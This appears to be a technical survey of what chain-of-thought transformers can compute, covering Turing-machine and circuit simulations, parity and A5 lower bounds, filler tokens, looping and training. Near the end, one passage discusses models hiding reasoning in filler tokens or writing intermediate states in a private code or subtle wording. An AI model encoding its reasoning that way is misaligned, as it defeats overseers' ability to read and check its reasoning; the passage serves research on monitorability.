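
### Simulating a Turing machine

A Turing machine adds memory to an automaton. It has a finite list of states and one or more tapes divided into cells. A head on each tape reads and writes one cell at a time, then moves one cell. The machine is slow, but it can carry out any algorithm.

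A transformer can't overwrite a token, so to simulate a Turing machine, Merrill and Sabharwal have it write a log of changes to the tape. Each token records the state the machine enters, the symbols it writes and the directions its tape heads move. The transformer uses this log to reconstruct the symbols the machine reads next.

Take a machine with one work tape that has completed five steps:

| Step | Head position | Symbol written | Move |
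|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | a | Right |
| 2 | 1 | b | Right |
| 3 | 2 | c | Left |
| 4 | 1 | d | Left |
| 5 | 0 | e | Right |

To carry out step 6, the network needs the current head position. This is the sum of all moves so far, with each move right counted as +1 and each move left as −1: 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. The machine was also at position 1 in steps 2 and 4. It wrote d in step 4, the more recent of the two, so the cell now contains d.

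An attention head can average over i earlier tokens but cannot sum over them, so it returns h/i rather than h, where h is the position of the machine's head. The same position therefore appears as a different fraction at every token. The hash φ removes this difference, because multiplying both its inputs by i leaves it unchanged: φ(h/i, 1/i) = φ(h, 1). A second lookup compares the current hash with those at earlier tokens. A small extra term in the attention score favours recent tokens, so the lookup retrieves the latest visit to the cell. If no earlier token has the same hash, the machine has never visited the cell, so the cell is blank.

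In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, this lookup requires a strict causal mask, which hides a token's own position as well as later ones. With an ordinary causal mask, each token would match itself.

The transformer writes one token for each step of the machine, so polynomially many tokens are enough for every problem in P. Conversely, an ordinary computer can run the transformer. It compares each new token's query with all earlier keys, so an input of N symbols and a chain of t tokens takes about (N + t)² operations, ignoring logarithmic factors. This total is polynomial in N if t is, so a transformer with polynomially many steps cannot solve anything outside P.

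By the same bounds, transformers with chains of about N tokens can do everything a Turing machine does in a number of steps proportional to N, including recognising every regular language. An ordinary algorithm can reproduce their results in roughly N² time, with memory proportional to N. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore conclude that these transformers cannot recognise every context-free language (a class that covers nested structures such as matched brackets) unless these languages can all be parsed in roughly quadratic time.

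With a chain of about N² tokens, a transformer can decide whether a directed graph has a path between two given points. Searching the graph takes linear time on a computer that can jump to any memory address, but up to quadratic time on a Turing machine, which has to move its head to each address. Researchers believe, but have not proved, that no log-precision transformer can solve this problem in a single pass.

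### Evaluating a circuit one gate at a time

Li and colleagues use a chain of thought to evaluate Boolean circuits. They number the inputs and gates so that each gate comes after everything it depends on. The transformer then writes the value of one gate per token, so a circuit with T gates takes T steps, whatever its depth.

A circuit for parity could combine two bits with four gates, by requiring that at least one of them is 1 but not both. In the running example the inputs have numbers 1 to 5, and the first four gates compute the parity of the first two bits, 1 and 0:

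| Gate | Type | Takes its inputs from | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | OR | 1 and 2 | 1 |
| 7 | AND | 1 and 2 | 0 |
| 8 | NOT | 7 | 1 |
| 9 | AND | 6 and 8 | 1 |

Gate 9 computes the parity of the first two bits, and gates 10 to 13 combine it with the third bit. The whole circuit takes 16 tokens for five bits, compared with five tokens for writing only the parity states. Circuit evaluation is a general method, so it doesn't give the shortest chain for a particular task.

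The position encodings specify which gate the transformer computes next and where its inputs are. For example, when the transformer is about to write the value of gate 9, the last token is at position 8, and the encoding there specifies an AND gate with inputs from positions 6 and 8. Attention retrieves those two values, and a feed-forward layer applies the gate. An iteration head has to compute which position to attend to, whereas this network gets that information directly from its position encoding.

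Each encoding has to store a few gate numbers in binary, so the width grows with the logarithm of N. The precision can stay constant because no head needs to average over a long input.

Putting the circuit in the position encodings makes the model non-uniform, because each input length needs its own circuit and therefore its own set of encodings. This is why the model reaches P/poly, which is larger than P and includes some problems that no algorithm can solve. For example, the encodings for length N could store whether the Nth computer program ever halts. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction lacks this advantage because one set of weights must work for every length.

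### Parity and permutations of five objects

The proofs above show how intermediate steps solve a problem, but not that the problem needs them. It needs them only if a transformer can't solve it in a single pass. Parity and the composition of permutations differ in this respect, although a transformer can use the same fetching pattern for both.

The 60 even permutations of five objects, which are those made with an even number of swaps, form the group A5. The task is to compose a list of N of them in order. The state is the combined permutation so far, and the successor function combines it with the next one. The table for this function has 60 × 60 = 3,600 entries, compared with 2 × 2 = 4 for parity.

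| | Parity | Composition in A5 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible states | 2 | 60 |
| Possible inputs at each step | 2 | 60 |
| Transitions | 4 | 3,600 |
| Does the order of the inputs matter? | No | Yes |
| Position among the classes | In TC0 | NC1-complete |
| Log precision, single pass | Possible | Impossible if TC0 and NC1 differ |
| Log precision, about N steps | Possible | Possible |

With a chain of thought, both tasks require the network to fetch item t and combine it with the last state. The only difference is that A5 needs a larger lookup table. With one hidden unit for each combination, the feed-forward layer for A5 has 3,600 units, regardless of N.

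A problem is NC1-complete if it is in NC1 and constant-depth circuits can translate every other problem in NC1 into it. Composition in A5, the group of even permutations of five objects, is in NC1 because a circuit can combine the permutations in pairs, as with parity. Barrington proved in 1986 that composing permutations of five objects is NC1-complete. Li and colleagues apply his theorem to the group of all 120 permutations, but his method needs only the even ones.

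Barrington's method turns logic gates into lists of permutations. Let σ be the cycle that sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 5 and 5 back to 1, and let τ be the cycle 1 → 3 → 5 → 4 → 2 → 1. To compute the AND of two bits, apply

σ, τ, σ⁻¹, τ⁻¹

in this order, but leave out σ and its inverse if the first bit is 0, and τ and its inverse if the second bit is 0. If either bit is 0, whatever remains cancels and the objects end up where they started. If both bits are 1, the result is the cycle 1 → 3 → 2 → 5 → 4 → 1, so the outcome reveals the AND. Because this is again a cycle of all five objects, it can serve as a building block for another gate.

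Each level of gates makes the list about four times as long, so a circuit of depth log_2 N becomes a list of about 4^(log_2 N) = N² permutations, which is polynomial in N. Parity cannot encode an AND gate this way because adding bits does not depend on order, so the four operations would always cancel.

If a log-precision transformer could compose any number of A5 permutations in a single pass, the task would be in TC0. Every other problem in NC1 would then be in TC0 too, and the two classes would be equal. If they differ, as most researchers believe, the transformer needs intermediate steps for this task. This argument doesn't apply to parity, because parity is in TC0 and some constant-depth transformers compute it without intermediate steps.

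Whether a constant-depth transformer can compute parity in a single pass depends on its numerical precision. With constant precision, a single pass can compute only functions in AC0, which does not contain parity. Such a model therefore provably needs intermediate steps to compute parity on long inputs, and the proof requires no unproved assumption about TC0 and NC1. Constant precision prevents the model from counting. For example, the bfloat16 format, which many language models use, has no number between 256 and 258, so a running total that rises by 1 each time stops at 256.

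Experiments on shorter inputs may not reveal this limit. Li and colleagues point out that 16-bit numbers behave like log precision at the lengths they tested. They also trained shallow transformers on addition modulo 7, which is in TC0, as parity is. The models solved inputs of moderate length without a chain of thought but did much better with one, especially on long inputs. Higher accuracy with chain of thought is therefore not evidence that a task lies outside TC0.

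### Soft attention and chains of unlimited length

If the number of intermediate steps is unlimited, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine for as long as the machine runs. Most proofs of this assume hard attention. Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic gave an early proof for the encoder–decoder design, which processes the input and the output in separate stacks of layers.

Jiang and colleagues proved that transformers with soft attention and intermediate steps can run any algorithm, by having them simulate counter machines instead of tape machines. A counter machine stores a few whole numbers, adds constants to them and tests whether they are zero, which is enough to run any algorithm. Soft attention suits this simulation because a head that averages over all tokens can compare how often different tokens occur.

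They use parity as an example. The machine starts with the number of 1s and subtracts 2 until it reaches zero. For every subtraction, the transformer writes a "subtract" token, and it obtains the current value of the counter as

(number of 1s in the input) − 2 × (number of "subtract" tokens)

With four 1s, the counter goes from 4 to 2 to 0 and the model accepts the string as even. In the running example, it goes from 3 to 1 to −1, where no rule applies, so the model rejects the string. The network never fetches an individual bit, and its tokens don't encode the parity so far. A chain of thought can therefore compute parity without an iteration head.

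Without position information, the method works for any computable property that depends only on how often each symbol occurs, but not for properties such as being a palindrome. To cover all computable properties, Jiang and colleagues add a relative position encoding, which changes a head's attention between two tokens according to their positions. The model first writes dummy tokens until the binary digits of the sequence length encode where each symbol occurs in the input. The counter machine can then recover the input from these lengths.

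Spelling out 20 binary digits this way can take over a million tokens. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) compare several constructions in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* and find that this one needs exponentially many tokens in the number of machine steps, and precision proportional to the number of steps. Kolaitis and Sengupta list the same result under log precision. The two descriptions are compatible if log precision means logarithmic in the length of the whole sequence, because the logarithm of an exponentially long chain is proportional to the machine's running time.

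Brösamle and Eckstein avoid the exponential overhead by giving up constant depth. For a machine that runs for at most t steps, their network's depth and width grow with log t. The network uses soft attention and a number of tokens proportional to the running time, and it still works under heavy rounding, but each time limit requires its own network.

Some transformer designs remain limited even with unlimited intermediate steps. Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder–Decoder Transformers*, studied models with soft attention, constant floating-point precision and no position encodings. However many tokens these models generate, their decisions can depend only on how often each symbol occurs in the input, counted up to some fixed limit. If the limit is 100, they cannot distinguish an input with 101 ones from one with 102, so they cannot compute parity. The generated tokens eventually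 repeat in a loop, after which further steps add nothing.

### The cost of running ordinary algorithms

Simulating a Turing machine is an inefficient way to run most algorithms. Textbooks usually assume the Word RAM model, in which a machine can read or write any memory address in one step. In this model, sorting a million items takes about 20 million steps, ignoring constant factors. A Turing machine may have to cross much of its tape for every access, so the same sort could take it up to about 20 trillion steps. A transformer that writes one token for each of those steps would have to write just as many tokens.

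*Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (Li, Svete and colleagues, 2026) simulates the Word RAM directly. The chain of thought is again a log of changes, and each entry is a memory address and the value written there. Attention reads an address by finding its latest entry. The number of tokens per step grows only with the square of the logarithm of the sum of the input length and the running time, or with the logarithm itself if the program does not multiply or divide. For the sort, this is roughly 500 million tokens, again ignoring constant factors.

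The version without multiplication and division is close to the best possible. A memory word for this sort has about 24 bits, and with a fixed vocabulary, the minimum number of tokens needed to express an arbitrary memory word grows with its length.

| Model | Attention | Precision | Width | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with ordinary tokens | Unique hard, choosing the latest match | Constant | Grows as (log N)² | No |
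| Transformer that passes vectors between steps | Average hard | Log | Fixed | Yes |
| Transformer with one added recurrent layer | Average hard | Log | Fixed | Yes |

One of the fixed-width models feeds vectors back to itself in addition to tokens, and the other has a recurrent layer that carries information from each position to the next, so neither is a standard transformer with a written chain of thought. It remains unknown whether such an efficient simulation exists for a standard transformer of fixed width.

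A standard model has trouble converting between the bits in its chain and the compact codes it uses to look up addresses. An iteration head for parity doesn't need this conversion because its whole state fits in one token.

### From existence to training

As Merrill and Sabharwal point out, the simulations prove that suitable weights exist but don't show that training finds them. Only the upper limits apply directly to trained models.

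Jiang and colleagues prove that their models generalize from short inputs to inputs of any length, provided that the training inputs are long enough and an idealised learning procedure selects the weights. This procedure looks for a simple transformer that fits every input up to a given length. Gradient descent, the method used in practice, has no such guarantee.

They also trained transformers on five arithmetic tasks, including recognising prime numbers, with counter-machine steps as the chain of thought. Training inputs had up to 100 symbols and test inputs up to 300. When numbers were written as rows of identical symbols, accuracy on inputs of 201 to 300 symbols was at least 99.7 per cent, even without position encodings. When numbers were written in binary, accuracy was 100 per cent with the relative position encoding and zero without it. These results match the theory's predictions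 about when position information is necessary, but they cover only a few tasks.

Brösamle and Eckstein tested whether theorems about more realistic models predict training results better. They trained small transformers to imitate a standard search algorithm on Sudoku puzzles. With an ordinary chain of thought, the models failed when the chain exceeded a certain length. Log-precision theory suggests using more bits per number to handle longer chains, while Brösamle and Eckstein's own theorem suggests using a larger network. Moving from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference, but larger networks did better on long chains. Small models also solved very hard puzzles if they periodically replaced the chain with a summary, which kept the context short.

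They caution that training achieves less than their theorem for regular languages suggests, because transformers are hard to train on automata tasks even when they can represent the solution.

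## How many intermediate steps parity needs

A transformer can solve parity by writing one state per input bit, but this is slow for long inputs. A million bits take a million tokens, and the model has to generate them one after another.

*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang, Rofin and Hahn) proves that a transformer with unique hard attention needs a chain of thought at least proportional to N in length to compute the parity of N bits. Writing the parity of every prefix is therefore optimal up to a constant factor. A larger network might need only one token for every ten bits, but √N tokens are too few once the input is long enough.

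The theorem assumes that the number of layers and heads stays fixed as the input grows, but almost everything else can vary. The vectors can get wider, each input length can have its own network, and the position encodings and feed-forward layers can be arbitrary. The chain's vocabulary can also grow, so adding a separate token for every count from 0 to N would not help. Chain length here means the length of the longest chain the network writes for any string of N bits.

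For a fixed vocabulary, the previous section's parallel check of all possible chains shows that chains of about log N tokens are too short to compute parity, because these transformers compute only functions in AC0. That argument does not extend to much longer chains.

### Why one position per head is not a proof

A hard-attention head reads one position, but which position it reads can also carry information about the bits it does not read. Counting the bits read is therefore not enough to prove the result, even though a network with few heads reads few bits per token and seems to need about N tokens to read them all.

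As an illustration that is not from the paper, suppose each token in the chain records the position of the last 1 found and the parity so far. A head can then jump to the next 1, however many 0s lie in between. On a string of 1,000 bits with only three 1s, the network has the answer after three tokens, without fetching most of the bits. This is consistent with the theorem because the bound concerns the worst string of each length, and a string of 1,000 ones still takes 1,000 tokens. Amiri and colleagues leave the average chain length as an open problem.

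### The proof

The proof extends Hahn's method for a single pass, which fixes some input bits to control where the heads attend.

The proof starts with the input alone. Hahn's original theorem limits how many free bits the final output depends on. A token in the chain can attend to any input position in any layer, so Amiri and colleagues need the same limit for the vector at every input position in every layer. They show that a single set of fixed bits works for all layers, whereas applying the original theorem to each layer separately would give a different set each time. This step leaves at least CN bits free, where C is any chosen fraction below 1. Each vector depends on at most c of these free bits, and c does not grow with N.

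The proof then goes through the chain one token at a time. The vectors at the last input position determine the first token and depend on few free bits, so fixing those bits fixes the token. The network reads this token back at a new position, where the starting vector is also fixed.

For each first-layer head at that position, the proof finds the position that can reach the highest attention score under some setting of the free bits. If this highest-scoring position is in the chain, its vector is already fixed, so the head attends there whatever the free bits are. If it is in the input, its vector depends on at most c free bits, and the proof sets these to the values that give the highest score. The head then attends there whatever the remaining bits are. Repeating this for H heads in each of L layers fixes at most cHL bits and determines the next token.

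A chain of M tokens uses up at most cHLM bits in this way. Its last token is the answer, so the answer is settled as well. As in Hahn's proof, a network that is always right cannot leave any bit free at this point, so to within rounding it must have

M ≥ CN / (cHL)

For example, with a million bits, C = 0.9, one head, two layers and an invented value of c = 20, each token uses at most 40 of the 900,000 free bits. After 10,000 tokens, at least 500,000 bits are still free, so the chain is too short. It needs at least 22,500 tokens.

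An iteration head shows why the argument fails for longer chains. At step t the head attends to position t regardless of the bits, so the proof can fix only x_t. The proof therefore fixes one bit per token, and after N tokens it has no bits left to fix.

The theorem describes how the chain must grow but is little help in estimating practical lengths. With the figures given earlier for Hahn's proof (one head and k = 10), c is over 400 million after two layers, and the formula gives a lower bound of only about one token per billion bits. A more careful count could improve this bound, but the constant would still depend heavily on the network's size.

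### Other regular languages

Amiri and colleagues also show that, under unique hard attention, a transformer can recognise a regular language without a chain if the language is in AC0, and otherwise needs a chain of at least linear length. No regular language therefore needs an intermediate length such as √N.

The set of strings without two adjacent 1s belongs to the first group, because a network can check all positions for a violation in parallel. Parity and composition in A5 belong to the second group, although they differ under log precision.

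The proof for languages outside AC0 relies on a theorem by Barrington and others. It implies that each of these languages has two blocks of symbols, u and v, of equal length, such that recognising certain strings of these blocks means counting the u's modulo some number greater than 1. Replacing every 1 in a bit string with u and every 0 with v therefore turns the counting problem into one of recognising the language. A short chain for the language would then give a short chain for counting, which the main theorem rules out.

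The same method gives linear bounds for the middle digit of a product and for the median of a list. Proving that some problem needs many more steps, such as N², would be much harder. A chain can simulate a Turing machine at about one token per step, so the proof would also show that the problem takes about N² steps on a Turing machine. Complexity theorists have struggled to prove such bounds even for problems they believe take far more steps.

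### Shortened chains in trained networks

A constant factor still matters in practice. Amiri and colleagues tested how much of the chain a trained network can skip. They trained two-layer transformers with two heads per layer on inputs of 1 to 500 bits, using chains that contained either every prefix parity or only every k-th one. With k = 3, a 500-bit input needs about 167 tokens, and each new state depends on the last state and three input bits.

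The networks succeeded up to about k = 3, averaged over three runs. The theorem does not explain why they failed beyond that, because a chain with every tenth parity still grows in proportion to N, and the trained networks used soft attention, which can compute parity without any chain. The failures show only that training did not find a solution in 30,000 updates. Every network had two heads per layer, so the experiment also doesn't show whether more heads would allow larger gaps.

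Each network handled only one input length and one chain length, so these results don't show whether a shortened chain can work at many input lengths.

For composition in A5, He and colleagues found that networks trained to write only every k-th product stayed at chance accuracy for every k above 1. They conclude that a chain helps only when its length grows with the input, but this doesn't explain the failure at k = 2, where the chain has N/2 tokens and still grows with the input. Limited capacity is also an unlikely explanation, because in a separate experiment their four-layer networks tracked about 30 products in a single pass when training supplied the correct product at every position. The networks should therefore be able to multiply two new elements per token, and they probably fail because the shortened chain gives them too little guidance during training.

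### Soft attention and the open question

The main objection to the linear bound is that it depends on the type of attention. Chiang and Cholak's soft-attention transformer computes parity with no intermediate tokens, so no positive lower bound holds for a class of models that includes it.

Amiri and colleagues accept this, but argue that what soft attention can represent is too optimistic a guide to what transformers do in practice. Parity is highly sensitive to its input, and Hahn and Rofin's work on sharpness suggests that transformers will struggle to learn it on long inputs whatever the attention type. Amiri and colleagues also point out that most known chain-of-thought constructions work with hard attention.

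This is a reasonable case for taking the bound seriously, but it combines a theorem about representation with evidence about training, and it does not prove that a trainable soft-attention network needs a linear chain. Amiri and colleagues therefore leave open whether any realistic model of transformers allows sublinear chains that training can find, for parity or their other sensitive tasks. If not, they suggest, language models may need external tools or a different architecture for such tasks.

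Writing the number of 1s in binary and then reading off whether it is odd takes only about log N digits, but it doesn't remove the difficulty. The last digit of the count is the parity, so writing that digit is as sensitive to the input as giving the answer directly.

Another candidate would divide 1,024 bits into 32 blocks of 32 and write one state per block, so each step would depend on 33 bits. In general, this takes √N tokens, and each step has a sensitivity of about √N instead of N. Soft attention can represent such a chain, and Cabannes and colleagues trained networks to compute the parity of up to 32 bits in a single pass. But the failures beyond about k = 3 suggest that learning many such steps together is much harder.

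### Filler tokens

Filler tokens, such as a row of identical dots, are another way to give a model more computation before it answers. Goyal and colleagues reported that language models trained with filler tokens did better on some question-answering and mathematics benchmarks.

Filler tokens differ from a written chain because their content is known in advance. The network can process all of them in parallel, and no result returns to the first layer. They add positions at which the network can compute, but they don't add sequential steps.

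Amiri and colleagues prove that, with unique hard attention, the number of filler tokens a transformer needs to compute the parity of N bits grows faster than any polynomial in N. A transformer of this type computes a function in AC0, and such functions have an average sensitivity of at most some power of the logarithm of the total length. Parity has a sensitivity of N, so the total length must be large enough to raise this limit to at least N. If the limit were the square of the base-2 logarithm, for example, 100 bits would need a total length of at least 2^10 = 1,024, and 10,000 bits would need at least 2^100, or about 10^30.

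They also give a construction that works with about 2^N filler tokens, one for each possible input. Each filler position stores one string and uses a head to check for a bit where the input differs from that string. Only the position with the matching string finds none. In the running example 1 0 1 1 0, this is the 23rd of 32 filler tokens, because the numbering starts with 00000 and 10110 is 22 in binary. A second layer finds that position and retrieves the parity stored there. For 50 bits, the method would need about 10^15 tokens.

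London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, reach a more favourable result for soft attention. With a polynomial number of filler tokens, which they call pause tokens, constant-precision transformers can compute exactly the functions in AC0, and log-precision transformers exactly those in TC0. In their construction, each filler token represents a gate or a connection in a circuit. Two transformer layers compute one circuit layer, first copying the inputs to the connections and then combining them at the gates.

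Log-precision transformers can therefore compute parity without filler tokens. London and Kanade prove that filler tokens increase what constant-precision transformers can compute, but they could not prove this for log precision.

In *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) found that precision and depth affect what a transformer with polynomially many filler tokens can compute, but width and the choice between soft and average hard attention do not, provided that each position has enough bits to encode its own number.

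| Constant-depth model with polynomially many filler tokens | What it can compute | Parity |
|---|---|---|
| Unique hard attention | Only functions in AC0 | No |
| Soft or average hard attention, constant precision | Exactly AC0 | No |
| Soft or average hard attention, log precision | Exactly TC0 | Yes |

The constant-precision result also depends on how the network handles overflow. London and Kanade assume that a number exceeding the largest representable value is capped at that value. If it wrapped around to the smallest value instead, the equivalence with AC0 would fail, because a sum that wraps around keeps a count modulo a fixed number.

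### Learning to use filler tokens

London and Kanade also trained two-layer transformers with four heads per layer on parity, using inputs of 20 to 300 bits. With a causal mask and no filler tokens, accuracy fell to chance by 100 bits. Without the mask, accuracy was nearly perfect until about 200 bits. With the mask and N filler tokens, the networks did better still.

However, the networks had substantial help during training. When trained only on the final answer, none did better than chance at any length. The successful networks with filler tokens were also trained on a label at each filler position, indicating whether the input contained at least one 1, at least two 1s, and so on. The running example has three 1s, so its labels would be 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0. These labels teach the network the first layer of a threshold circuit for parity, leaving it to learn only the step from the count to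 the answer.

For the masked network without filler tokens, the label at each input position was the parity of the bits so far. The network could not use the threshold labels in the same way, because only its last position can see the whole input. But most of its labels were long parities that it had to compute in a single pass, and a threshold is a much less sensitive function than a long parity. The comparison therefore changes the labels as well as the number of tokens.

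The unmasked network is a fairer comparison because it had threshold labels but no extra tokens. Its strong results suggest that much of the benefit came from the labels and from access to the whole input. In averages over three runs, the filler tokens account for the further improvement beyond about 200 bits.

This also fits the results of Amiri and colleagues, whose networks learned to write dots followed by the answer. The dots did not help the networks learn parity on longer inputs, even when there were many more dots than input bits.

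### Combining bits in pairs

Extra layers are a much more efficient substitute for written steps. A network can compute the parity of each pair of bits, then combine these results in pairs, and continue until one bit is left:

| Round | Running example | Number of values, starting from 1,024 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 0 1 1 0 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 1 0 0 | 512 |
| 2 | 1 0 | 256 |
| 3 | 1 | 128 |
| 10 | | 1 |

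The number of rounds is log_2 N, rounded up. One layer per round is enough if the position encodings indicate where each partner is. Attention then fetches the partner's value, and the feed-forward layer combines the two values. A ten-layer network can therefore compute the parity of 1,024 bits, even with unique hard attention. The linear bound does not apply because the number of layers grows with the input.

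Ten written tokens could not replace the ten layers. In the first round, a layer computes 512 results at once and passes them all to the next round, while writing a token returns only one result to the network.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, prove that the same approach works for every regular language. Instead of a bit, each position stores a table of how its block of symbols changes every possible state. The network can combine the tables of neighbouring blocks before it knows the state at the start of either one. The polynomial task from the iteration-head experiments shows how this works. The inputs x_3 and x_4 together change the state s_2 into

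x_3x_4 · s_2 + x_4 + 1 mod 11

so a network can summarise their combined effect with the two numbers x_3x_4 and x_4 + 1, whatever s_2 is.

Their general construction takes more than one layer per round. With weights that can differ between layers and input lengths, it uses 4⌈log_2 N⌉ + 5 layers, or 45 for 1,024 symbols. They also give a looped version, which applies the same block of layers repeatedly. For 1,024 symbols, it runs an eight-layer block ten times and then nine final layers, 89 in all. Some of the extra layers are needed to work out each position's role in a round without special position encodings. The looped network also has to clear old results from the residual stream before it reuses the block, but the same weights work for every input length, and only the number of repetitions changes.

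The formula also gives the longest input that a network of fixed depth can handle. For any regular language, 32 layers allow six rounds, and so 64 symbols, while 80 layers allow 18 rounds, or 262,144 symbols. The paper's introduction gives higher limits of 107 and 440,000 symbols, but these allow a fractional number of rounds, when the number must be whole. For parity alone, the simpler method with one layer per round can handle much longer inputs.

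Merrill and Sabharwal also trained networks of different sizes on A5, giving them the correct product at every position. The best networks needed about 4.8 more layers for each doubling of the length they could handle. Doubling the width of a six-layer network added only about seven symbols to that length. These numbers probably depend on the training setup, since the fitted formula gives about 31 symbols for eight layers, while the eight-layer networks of He and colleagues handled about 110.

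Looping can also make up for low precision. Svete and colleagues show that with polynomial padding and about log N repetitions, constant-precision transformers can compute everything in AC1, the class of problems solvable by circuits like those of AC0 but with depth proportional to log N. AC1 contains NC1 and therefore parity.

Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, are less optimistic about looping for tracking state. Looping only delays the point at which a network that updates its state one input at a time runs out of layers. The pairwise method avoids one-at-a-time updates but requires a compact way to combine updates, which an arbitrary successor function may not have. Mozer and colleagues also note that proofs about logarithmic depth show that a solution exists, not that a network can learn it.

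### Computation without written steps

He and colleagues prove that if meaningless filler tokens replace the content of a chain of thought, a transformer's accuracy cannot exceed that of the best constant-depth circuit of comparable size. At constant precision, accuracy on the parity of long random strings therefore falls almost to 50 per cent. At log precision, the theorem doesn't limit accuracy on parity, because the corresponding constant-depth circuits can compute it perfectly. For A5 at log precision, accuracy falls to the level of guessing, provided that TC0 and NC1 differ in the way most researchers expect.

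A model could still solve many tasks of moderate length without writing out intermediate steps. The limits apply as inputs grow while the depth stays fixed, and the pairwise method shows that a few dozen layers can handle long inputs. Training can sometimes teach a model to do the written steps within its layers instead, as in the earlier experiment that gradually shortened the chain for 16-bit parity.

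London and Kanade think models are unlikely to use filler tokens to hide their reasoning. Their networks needed labels for parallel computations, whereas the reasoning in ordinary training data is usually sequential. This is an argument about what training tends to produce, and the parity experiments support it only for small networks.

The linear bound also does not guarantee that a person could understand the chain, because it applies only to the number of tokens and not to their meaning. A model could write the parity states in a private code, or as small variations in wording, and still satisfy the bound. It could also pass vectors between steps instead of tokens. He and colleagues show that a constant number of these hidden steps does not overcome the limits of constant depth, but if the number grows with the input, hidden steps can do the same sequential work as written ones.

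## Why training on intermediate steps makes parity learnable

A small network can carry out the parity loop, but training still has to find the right weights. Most proofs about this training problem concern subset parity, where the learner must also discover which bits count. Final answers give gradient descent almost no information about which bits those are, even when the network could easily represent the solution, while written intermediate steps reveal them a piece at a time.

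### The missing signal

With 20 bits and a secret subset of 10, there are 184,756 candidate subsets. The parities of any two candidates agree on exactly half of all strings. For example, the parities of {1, 3} and {2, 3} agree only when bits 1 and 2 are equal.

Gradient descent needs a signal for which way to move each weight. If bits and labels are written as +1 and −1 and the loss is half the squared error, the target parity h affects the gradient for a weight only through the average of h(x)g(x) over all strings, where g(x) is the rate at which the network's output changes with that weight. Because the candidate parities are uncorrelated, the squares of these averages, summed over all candidates, cannot exceed the average of g(x)². With 184,756 candidates, the mean square is at most 1/184,756 of the average of g(x)², so the part of the gradient that depends on the target is typically at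 most about 1/430 of the size of g. For subsets of 50 out of 100 bits, that limit is about one part in 300 trillion.

In practice, training estimates this average from n strings, with a random error of about 1/√n. By this rough calculation, the signal exceeds the noise only when the number of examples approaches the number of candidates.

Other methods don't have this difficulty, as Kim and Suzuki (2024) point out in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*. Let c_i be 1 if bit i belongs to the secret subset and 0 if it doesn't. Each labelled string is then a linear equation. For example, the string 1 0 1 1 0 with the label 1 means that c_1 + c_3 + c_4 is odd. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, finds the subset from a number of examples proportional to N, in about N³ operations. With 20 bits, slightly over 20 random strings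 are usually enough if all the labels are correct.

The difficulty therefore lies in the learning method, though not in every use of gradient descent. Abbe and Sandon have shown that gradient descent can train specially designed networks to solve parity in polynomial time. A proof that training on answers fails must therefore restrict the learner. Kim and Suzuki restrict theirs to gradients averaged over all the examples, each with a small error.

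### Learning a tree of two-bit parities

Kim and Suzuki use the pairwise method on the k secret bits, but with one written step for each two-bit parity in the tree. This takes k − 1 steps, so four bits take three steps.

The transformer has one layer and one attention head. Its attention scores depend only on position, and it learns separate attention weights for each step. The feed-forward layer is fixed in advance and applies a function φ with φ(0) = −1 and φ(1) = φ(−1) = 1. Bits are represented as 1 and −1, so the parity of two values is their product. If the head gives half its weight to each of two values a and b, their average is 0 when they differ and 1 or −1 when they are equal, so φ returns ab. Training only has to find which two positions each step should attend to.

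With teacher forcing, the network receives the correct earlier steps during training instead of its own. It can then learn all the steps at the same time, because the values it needs to combine are correct from the start. Attention begins uniform, and the gradient for each step compares its label with the products of pairs of earlier values. Over 10,000 examples, the right pair contributes 10,000 to the total because its product always matches the label, while a wrong pair contributes about 100 because matches and mismatches nearly cancel. A single large update can therefore move nearly all the attention to the right two positions.

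The table below gives the rates Kim and Suzuki prove for N input bits, where ε is any positive constant. A model that always answers 0, halfway between the two labels, has an error of 1.

| Training | Examples | Gradient updates | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Exponential in N | Any polynomial number | Exponentially close to 1 |
| Final answers only | About N^(11+ε) | Up to about N^(ε/4) | At least 1/2 |
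| Steps, with teacher forcing | About N^(2+ε) | 1 | At most about N^(−ε/8) |
| Steps, without teacher forcing | About N^(2+ε), plus unlabelled strings | log_2 k | Shrinks exponentially in a small power of N |

The two negative results assume that k grows in proportion to N and that an adversary can choose the error in each gradient, up to a fixed size. Because the gradients for different subsets are so similar, the adversary can hide the differences between them. Rounding and sampling errors in ordinary training are not chosen this way, so the negative results do not strictly cover it. The positive results hold for any gradient error up to about N^(−2−ε/8), including one chosen by an adversary.

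With polynomially many examples, the proved gap is small. For N = 64 and ε = 1, the second row needs about 5 × 10²¹ examples and rules out success within about three updates, ignoring constant factors. The theorem excludes every polynomial number of updates only when there are exponentially many examples. More data strengthens the negative result because it shrinks the accidental correlations between different parities. These correlations are about 1/√n in a sample of n examples, and they make it harder to prove that the gradients carry no information.

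Without teacher forcing, each step reads the network's own earlier results, which are wrong at first. The labels still include every intermediate step, not just the final answer. Kim and Suzuki make three changes to stop early errors from spoiling later steps. First, the network computes all the steps in a level of the tree at once, so errors pass through log_2 k levels instead of k − 1 steps. Second, a filter checks on random unlabelled strings whether a level's results are informative, and blocks the level above until they are. Third, they round the weights to whole numbers after each update. With these changes, the network learns one level per update, so 32 secret bits take five updates.

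Kim and Suzuki also ran experiments with smaller learning rates, on 64-bit inputs with 8, 16 or 32 secret bits and 100,000 examples. With 32 secret bits, four versions of the model behaved as follows over 350 epochs:

| Training | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Final answer only | Attention stayed nearly uniform and the network learned nothing |
| Steps, reading its own results | Learned some steps but never the answer, and became unstable |
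| Steps, with teacher forcing | Solved the task |
| Steps, reading its own results, with the filter | Solved the task one level at a time |

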